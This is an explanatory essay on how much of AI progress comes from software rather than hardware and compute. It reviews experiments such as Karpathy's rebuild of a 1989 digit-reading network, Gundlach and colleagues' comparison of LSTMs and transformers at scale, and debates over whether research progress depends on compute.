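Here C is compute, t is time, and software adds the same amount each year. If compute grows exponentially, so that ln C = t, then the rating is ln t + t. It rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where the shrinking 1/t comes from hardware and the constant 1 comes from software. Hardware accounts for 41% of the improvement between t = 1 and t = 2, but only 20% between t = 1 and t = 10. A forecaster who applied the early split to later years would greatly overestimate hardware's contribution.

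The formula also helps explain why the two questions about the championship have such different answers. Suppose a new program's rating is ln 2 higher than an old one's at every amount of compute. To match the new program, the old one needs the square of the new program's compute. If the new program uses 1,000 units, the old one needs a million, or 1,000 times as much. If the new program uses a million units, the old one needs a trillion, or a million times as much.

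Christiano planned to measure how much software progress consists of adapting programs to bigger computers by comparing the compute ratio at the old level of play with the ratio at the new level. In the example above, the ratio grows a thousandfold even though the new program's advantage in rating points never changes. A growing ratio may therefore reflect the old program's diminishing returns rather than programmers' work to adapt the new one to bigger computers.

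In the same discussion, Mark Xu offered another way to reconcile the two views. He suggested that extra compute helps each algorithm a lot within some range and very little beyond it, and that new algorithms are better partly because their ranges extend further. Xu counted the resulting gains mainly as hardware progress because the extra compute produced them, although the new algorithms had made that compute useful. One could equally count them as software progress, for the same reason that either order of counting made sense in the SAT test.

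### A neural network from 1989

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a small network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original network was probably the first practical use of one trained entirely by backpropagation. In earlier networks, people had tuned some of the weights by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), from a course based on Karpathy's experiment.

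The original 1989 network had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast, and got 82 of 2,007 test images wrong, compared with 102 for the original. The error counts are not strictly comparable, because the original images are lost and Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. He also had to guess some details of the network and used a simpler training method.

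New hardware contributed a great deal to progress measured by training time, but almost nothing by itself to progress measured by accuracy, because the same network trained in the same way makes about the same mistakes on any machine. Training for longer did not help much either. The extra compute would have improved accuracy much only with a larger network, more data or better methods.

Karpathy then tried to improve the network with methods developed since 1989, while keeping its size about the same. He changed how the program scored errors, used a newer training algorithm and shifted the images slightly to create extra examples. He also randomly switched off parts of the network during training, which makes it less likely to memorise the examples. Together, these changes cut the number of errors from 82 to 32. They also made training almost four times as long, so the 1989 workstation would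 have needed nearly 12 days. Someone who knew these methods could therefore have reduced errors by about 60% on the original hardware.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer for images did worse than the old design. Other modern methods mostly stabilize the training of much larger networks, so they helped little here. Karpathy thought a time traveller in 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

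The experiment also shows that two kinds of software progress, better methods and more data, fixed some of the same errors. With the old methods and about seven times as many training images, the network made 54 errors. With the new methods and the extra images, it made 24. The extra images alone removed 28 errors and the new methods alone removed 50, which would add up to 78, but together they removed only 58.

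The old program trained more slowly on an A100, a powerful AI chip, than on the laptop, most likely because the network was tiny and processed one image at a time. Karpathy expected another hundredfold speed-up from processing all the images together, but that would have meant changing how the network learns. The A100 is therefore faster or slower than the laptop depending on whether we allow that change.

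### Seven years of language model recipes and data

For language models, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger grid in September 2026. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on all 49 combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

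This grid crosses two parts of software, recipes and data, so it can show whether improvements in them depend on each other. Because it doesn't cross software with hardware, it can't show how well an old recipe uses new hardware.

In training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes were worth 3.7 times as much. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress.

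Patel and Han found that the two kinds of progress were mostly independent. They trained each model in the full grid with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted its score by adding one number for the recipe and another for the data. These sums explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes both noise and interaction between recipe and data, which are hard to separate because Patel and Han trained each combination only once at this scale.

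But a small interaction in test scores can be a large one in units of compute. If the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiplied, the combined gain would be about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore overstate the total by a factor of three. Noise could explain some of the discrepancy, but even the upper end of their range, 1.65-fold a year, compounds to only about 20-fold.

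Their results may also not apply to the much larger models that AI companies train. Patel and Han suggest that many recipe changes, such as those that stop large training runs from becoming unstable, are valuable mainly because they make more compute usable. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP gets little benefit from these changes. Careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for text of mixed quality. So the ratio they measured between data and recipes could be quite different at the scale of the best current models.

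## Language models: software gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT and Olin College, used even smaller training runs than Patel and Han did, but measured how the gain changes with compute and extended that trend to larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated in 2024, and concluded that most of it came from two changes that both became much more valuable as training runs grew.

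*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cut its main estimate from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold in a November 2026 revision. The ICML conference's listing and most commentary on the paper still give the older figure.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older one, then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. They compared the models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 200 equally likely tokens.

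| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's values before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a training method that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, which marks a word's position by rotating its values | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
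| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier formula | 1.17× |
| Recent schedules for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these changes reduced the compute needed by even a factor of two. The papers that introduced such components tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did.

Multiplying the gains measured separately for each component overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying implied a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

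They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one component from a finished recipe treats it as the last one added, so the measured loss includes everything it gains from working with the others. Multiplying several such losses counts the same interactions more than once.

It is unclear how strong this effect is among the transformer's own components. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. The LSTM comparison is more robust, because the two methods give 7.9 and 5.9, both far below 21.7.

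Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested themselves. Either the earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain was far too high, or some innovations produced larger gains in larger models.

### Why the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens

To find out, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million. They trained every model on the same collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

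To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach a lower loss of 4.4, equivalent to choosing between about 80 equally likely tokens, it needed 29 times as much.

We can see why from the curves that they fitted to the results:

L = 1.9 + A/C^a

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. A and a differ between designs.

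| Design | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponent a sets how quickly reducible loss falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes 19% of the modern transformer's remaining reducible loss, but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the LSTM falls further behind with each tenfold increase.

To express the gap in units of compute, suppose a modern transformer trained with compute C has the same loss as an LSTM trained with compute C_L. Then

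39.7/C_L^0.067 = 86.2/C^0.093

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C_L/C = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is constant, and the second is C raised to a power of about 0.39, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer needs about 30 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as it does to reach 5.3. This multiplies the gain by 30^0.39, or about 3.7, raising it from 7.9 to 29.

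The modern and Retro transformers have almost the same exponent, and switching from SGD to AdamW also changed the slope little. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these improvements as scale-independent, meaning that they reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. This is a reasonable approximation over the range they tested. Over longer distances, even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 could matter. Taken literally, it would double the gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

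### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other change that grows with compute is a correction to how developers spend their budgets. Training takes about

C = 6·N·D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed budget, a model twice as large can therefore learn from only half as much text.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, N grows in proportion to C^0.73 and D in proportion to C^0.27, so a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later work traced the earlier mistake to using small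 test models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training any models. They assumed that the loss follows the formula from the Chinchilla work,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. With a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two rules give these results:

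| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

Kaplan's rule produces a large model trained on too little data. The Chinchilla rule would reach the same loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

This gain doesn't follow a simple power of compute. The two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so switching gains nothing there. By the same formulas, switching gives a gain of a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

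### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer trained under Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain. Rebalancing parameters and text gives a further factor of 3.7. The total gain is 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for all the other changes.

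Counted in doublings, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total and the rebalancing for 16%. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20% of software gains over nine years to the transformer. They warned that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, and the new experiments suggest something close to that.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the paper set out to explain. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the difference. The 22,000-fold estimate could also be too high, since Whitfill's argument about selection bias applies to it. Byrnes had found the paper's first version puzzling because it explained nearly the whole gain while leaving out innovations that should count, such as those that let models handle longer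 texts. The revised version explains less of the gain, so more of it could come from those innovations.

### Software progress without new software

If a software gain grows with compute, models can appear to become more efficient every year even though nobody changes the software. Suppose a company trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using the same recipe but steadily more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. After five years, it would appear to have increased more than elevenfold.

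Measured against ordinary ("dense") transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the same models show no growth in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale, so each model in the series is exactly twice as efficient as its dense equivalent. If we instead measure the models against transformers trained under Kaplan's rule, the growth rate changes from year to year.

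All three answers are correct, because each compares the models with a different baseline. The rate measured against LSTMs shows how much worse off we would be if nobody had invented the transformer. It is a poor guide to how fast people are finding new methods, and someone who extrapolates it could forecast years of rapid software progress that would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

This may have affected the historical estimates. Training compute has grown over time, so an estimate of progress per year can wrongly attribute gains from scaling up one old invention to the passage of time. A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the 2024 study made this error, because it included many models trained after 2018 at different dates and with different amounts of compute. In principle, if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should find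 no progress. But the commenter also noted that date and compute are strongly correlated in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of the paper to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did in reality, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. So without larger training runs, about half of the doublings in efficiency disappear, and almost all of the remaining ones come from the switch to transformers.

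The example with no growth depends on mixture of experts always giving a twofold gain, which is probably not true of recent designs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage over dense models rises as a power of compute, and also rises as the model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. According to Forethought, the gain is about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in that study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in another.

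Design choices could explain some of the disagreement. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that models with more experts do best with more text per active parameter. An experiment that gives mixture-of-experts and dense models the same amount of text per active parameter may therefore understate the benefit of experts. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of adding experts, developed after the period they studied, might be scale-dependent. If they are, the growth rate against dense transformers would no longer be zero.

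### Which advances depend on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided software improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent improvements give large gains at high compute but help little, or even do harm, at low compute. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips.

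Their estimates from published results suggest that the compute-dependent advances brought larger gains. The estimated gain is 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, compared with about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, an early method of rescaling a network's values.

The transformer figure comes from translation results in the original 2017 paper, where one of the transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that scale, the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain over LSTMs of roughly 90-fold. The translation results suggest a somewhat smaller gain. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the task was translation and the rival systems included one based on convolutional networks, but this is one of the few available checks outside the range of the small experiments.

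Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. Two of the methods they expected to be compute-dependent change the attention mechanism. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some values between parts of the mechanism. The table shows each method's compute-equivalent gain over a baseline without it. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

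| Method | Expected type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the results fit their two groups. The first two methods improved with scale, although neither became better than the baseline. But the combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a compute-independent advance. If the fall continued, these methods would save little in a large model.

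The table supports only tentative conclusions. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training well before the models had finished improving. The figures for the first two methods also don't fit the paper's definitions, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should give them a gain of at least 1.

The two papers also differ in how gains combine. Multiplying the separate gains from Sanderson and colleagues' three independent methods gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, slightly more than the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues thought that the methods might help one another, which would have made the combined gains larger than these products. The gains still came close to multiplying, unlike those in the Retro transformer, possibly because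 Sanderson and colleagues added methods to a simple model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a finished one.

Forecasters would benefit from knowing in advance whether a new method is compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that their compute-dependent examples all seemed to change the attention mechanism, but cautioned that this might be a coincidence. Mixture of experts doesn't fit the pattern well, because it usually replaces a different part of the transformer.

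### Small experiments and a long extrapolation

The main weakness of the 3,360-fold estimate is how far it extrapolates. The estimate is for transformers trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and points out that the relationship between gains and scale may itself change with scale.

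The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated even further. The LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is about eight powers of ten beyond the data. Nobody is likely to pay for a training run large enough to check this.

The fits look very good within the tested range, with narrow confidence intervals, but they are weak evidence for scales so far outside it. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they instead kept the coefficient A fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second test is too pessimistic, because it also changes the predictions at scales where they had measurements. But even in the first, the highest total is more than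 70 times the lowest. In both tests, the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain.

A 25% error in the gap is plausible because LSTMs are hard to tune fairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They searched for good learning rates and checked that two layers did worse than one, but they couldn't search every setting at every size. For example, the standard LSTM recipe, like Karpathy's improved network, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Leaving this step out reduced the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, about as much as an eightfold increase in compute would on the fitted curve.

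Better settings might leave the slope unchanged. If they made the LSTM eight times as efficient at every scale, the gain from switching to transformers would be one-eighth as large but would grow just as fast. It would be more serious if the right settings mattered more in larger LSTMs, because the fitted slope would then be too shallow and the extrapolated gain too large. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD was much worse than newer methods for training transformers, until someone found that the gap nearly disappears with small batches of text and the right settings.

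The transformer's exponent is better established. An independent study that used the same tokenizer on slightly different text found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to the 0.093 here. The Chinchilla work found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing relies on the Chinchilla curve, while the 352-fold gain relies mainly on the new curves. Multiplying the two gains is therefore slightly inconsistent, because it combines two different descriptions of how transformers improve with compute.

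Evidence from other studies is mixed but leans towards a real difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech by Droppo and Elibol, who also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Other studies found hardly any difference in slope between network designs, including between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. This suggests that changes in slope are rare, which fits the finding that only one of the tested changes to the network greatly altered the slope.

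The transformer's advantage over the LSTM probably grows with compute, but its size in 2023 is much less certain. The 3,360-fold figure is a sign that scale-dependent gains could explain most of the historical estimate, but it is too uncertain to treat as a measurement of those gains.

### Data and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, so their results leave out better data, which may be the largest source of software progress. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better recipes did in the small models they trained. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during about a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

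The omission matters most for the claim that small models have gained little from better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found the largest effects of technical progress in models well below the frontier, which seems to contradict that claim. But they measured scores on exam questions, which better data can raise a great deal, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text. Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones. Both findings can be true if small models improved mainly through better data.

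Byrnes discusses an example that supports this. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Both are transformers, so none of this 600-fold saving comes from replacing LSTMs. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Whatever the exact split, software for small models improved substantially.

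The benefit of data improvements may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper arguing that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but becomes harmful with enough compute. If so, a forecaster who measured the benefit of filtering on small models would overestimate it for large ones, the opposite of the error with transformers.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the paper tested only six innovations, while recent models use dozens more, including a training method called Muon that may contribute about a factor of two. A co-author replied that Muon, reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts are important, but that the paper covers only the period of the 2024 study, which ended in the first half of 2023. That is a fair defence of the paper as history, but it also means that applying the paper's split between the transformer and everything else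 to the models of 2026 would require new measurements.

Reinforcement learning is the biggest of these gaps. Forethought suspects that its gains grow with scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce the successful attempts, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. But no one has published a curve that relates these gains to compute. Such a curve would be hard to measure, because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training that also affect the result, and much of its value probably comes from helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on.

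Even a perfect set of curves would not explain why the most important algorithms worked best at large scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the experiments as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large training runs, a stronger claim than the LSTM data can support. It also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might put more effort into methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

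## Whether software progress depends on hardware progress

In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware had improved at such similar rates. Computing had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have kept within a factor of two of that pace. Hanson found this odd because huge companies develop chips in tightly coordinated research programmes, while algorithms seem to come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

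One of Hanson's examples was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 (3 powers of ten) and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000 (4.6 powers of ten). For solving large systems of equations, hardware contributed 4 powers of ten and software 6 over 25 years. For simulating many bodies that attract each other, hardware contributed 7 and software 10 over 30 years.

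The similarity between the rates of hardware and software progress may be partly an illusion, because people tend to quote problems on which algorithms improved unusually quickly. It also depends on what counts as hardware. For language models, the two rates are similar only if "hardware" includes the extra compute bought with larger budgets. Epoch AI guesses that software for language models improves tenfold a year. Counted in doublings, that is 1.4 times as fast as the fivefold annual growth of compute in the largest training runs, but almost six times as fast as the growth in chip performance per dollar.

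Hanson considered several explanations. Digital technologies might improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but many have improved far more slowly. Better programming tools might speed up work on both chips and algorithms, though people describing either field give these tools little credit. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but Hanson had not heard anyone say so.

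Hanson thought the best explanation was that hardware progress drives software progress. Researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but they need computers to test them. Better computers let them test more ideas, some of which beat the best existing method.

If this is right, the splits in earlier sections understate hardware's contribution. Software may have contributed 4.6 of the 7.6 powers of ten in the planning problem, but much of that software might not exist without the machines people used to develop it. Hulten's figures for US growth had a similar problem, but they understated technology's contribution instead. Technology's share nearly doubled once he counted the investment it had made possible.

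By 2013, individual processors had stopped getting much faster, but manufacturers could still put more of them to work at once. If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms that run in parallel should have kept improving at the old rate, while algorithms that work one step at a time should have improved more slowly. The switch from recurrent networks to transformers fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. Parallel methods run faster on new chips, so researchers would have had a reason to prefer them even if experiments played no role.

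### Experiments, large tests and research priorities

Hardware can affect software research in at least three ways, and the most direct is by paying for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to learn which ideas are any good, while chips are of little use until someone has an idea to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

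L^0.55 · E^0.45

where L is research labour, from people or AI, and E is research compute. Doubling the compute alone makes progress 37% faster.

Research compute is used for small tests, failed runs and, increasingly, the AI agents that write and check code, while training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Estimates for Chinese companies and for Ai2's OLMo 3 models are similar. A company could therefore keep its largest training run the same size for years while running many more experiments.

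Compute also lets researchers test ideas at full scale. A laboratory that can run only small tests might discard a method that would have worked well in a large model.

Shortly after publishing the question, Hanson added that people may already know better algorithms whose fixed overhead is too high to make them worth using on small machines. In that case, better hardware makes existing algorithms useful rather than helping people invent new ones. The distinction matters if compute stops growing, because researchers could still run new experiments on the machines they had, but algorithms that need larger machines would remain impractical.

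Third, hardware progress can change which software projects researchers choose. Suppose a team can work on one of two projects. One would halve the compute needed for a training run of any size. The other would save nothing today, but would quarter the compute needed for runs 100 times larger than today's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in under three years, and the team may well choose the second project. If compute stays flat, the second project never saves any compute. Economists call this effect directed technical change. After years of rapid growth in compute, the historical record would contain many methods for large runs, even if researchers could have found equally good methods for small ones.

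### Why history does not separate compute from researchers

Over the past decade, AI companies have hired more researchers every year and given them more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that staff at the leading companies grows 2- to 3-fold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If researchers triple each year and research compute grows 3.3-fold, total research effort grows between 3- and 3.3-fold, whatever weight we give to each. We can't infer the right weight from past software progress, because every weight predicts nearly the same record. A steady trend that depended only on time would fit about as well.

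Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, therefore looked elsewhere for the weight. They modelled AI research output as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. In standard economic theory, α equals the share of income that goes to equipment instead of staff. US research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, which gives an α of about 0.20.

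In Douglas and Verstyuk's model, computing power that doubles every two years would double research output every ten, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown. But scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that benchmark scores grew faster partly because AI's share of all computing power has risen, while their model holds it constant. They also caution that several decades of annual figures are a small sample when each year closely resembles the last.

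The same theory gives a very different answer with data from AI companies. According to one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves up to two thirds for compute. So the exponent on compute could be 0.20, 0.45 or 0.67, depending on the source.

Even a correct exponent describes only small changes. The next table compares Greenblatt's formula with another that has the same marginal effects but makes it harder to replace compute with labour:

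speed = 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/E)

Both formulas start from L = E = 1, and only the compute changes.

| Cut in research compute | Slowdown under Greenblatt's formula | Slowdown when labour is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 5-fold | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 100-fold | 7.9× | 46× |

The two formulas' predictions for a 10% cut are too close to tell apart, but their predictions for a hundredfold cut differ almost sixfold. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily companies can replace one input with the other from changes in relative prices, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive.

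Some forecasts assume that software progress depends on hardware progress. For example, Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model of a compute slowdown that investment in compute spills over into better algorithms, so software progress slows when compute growth does. This assumption rules out self-sustaining progress through software alone, regardless of the data.

A sudden change in compute alone would be better evidence of whether software progress depends on hardware progress. US export controls come closest to this, because they limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's engineers also designed their model around the slow links between their chips, which shows that hardware constraints can redirect research.

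But this is a poor test of whether software progress depends on compute. The hours in a final training run don't show how much compute went into experiments, and DeepSeek could read about methods that better-equipped laboratories had already tested. If every laboratory lost access to chips at the same time, there would be no better-equipped laboratories to learn from.

AI companies could run better tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams random amounts of staff and research compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so the paper also proposes using AI agents in place of the staff. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would at least separate the effects of two inputs that have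 always grown together.

### Can small experiments find methods for large models?

Henry Josephson, who worked on the compute-dependent advances that Sanderson and colleagues studied, drew a stronger conclusion from them in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI. He argued that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute "to develop and validate" and could not simply have been scaled up from small versions. If so, AI systems that tried to improve themselves with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding the most important advances.

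Josephson credited compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total gain. This figure seems to come from comparing the multiples directly. The team's estimates for the transformer and mixture of experts multiply to a 140- to 550-fold gain, while three compute-independent methods together gave about 3.5-fold. If these gains are counted in doublings, the compute-dependent share is about 80%, which leaves about 20% for the compute-independent methods.

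A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the post had confused whether a method helps large models more with whether researchers need large models to discover it. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final training runs used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest runs in 2025. The inventors had probably seen the benefits in even smaller tests.

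Multi-query attention shows how a method can help large models without needing a large experiment. An ordinary transformer stores separate information about each earlier word for each of its attention "heads", which work in parallel. Multi-query attention stores one set for all the heads, so it can be calculated on paper that a model with 64 heads needs a sixty-fourth as much memory for this information. But the team had measured how well models learned in training, while multi-query attention is meant to make finished models cheaper to run.

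Other gains may be predictable from a series of small runs. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. If a new method's advantage grows steadily over several small sizes, researchers can extend the curve and commit to the method before they have enough compute to use it fully.

This reply weakens Josephson's claim about discovery, but it has limits. The commenter conceded that the three examples were unusually large single advances, which are probably easier to spot in small tests. Companies keep their more recent methods secret, and these may be harder to predict from small runs. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is also tiny compared with a frontier model's training run, but it may not have been tiny for the laboratory that did it in 2017.

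Josephson made a similar point in reply to Tom Davidson, who had argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also noted that algorithms had kept improving even though the world could run fewer experiments at the scale of the largest models. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, for example, the number of such runs that the stock can support falls by about a third each year. Progress should have slowed if it required full-size experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to show whether a method is promising.

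A third commenter pointed out that software progress could depend on hardware progress even if small experiments are enough to discover new methods. If most new methods give larger gains at larger scales, moving to larger scales may have sustained the measured pace of software progress. With constant compute, each new method would then give a smaller gain, and returns to research would diminish faster. The commenter who had criticised Josephson accepted this point.

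Nobody in the exchange thought compute was unimportant. The first commenter estimated that cutting research compute to a fifth would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43, which also follows from survey figures used for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

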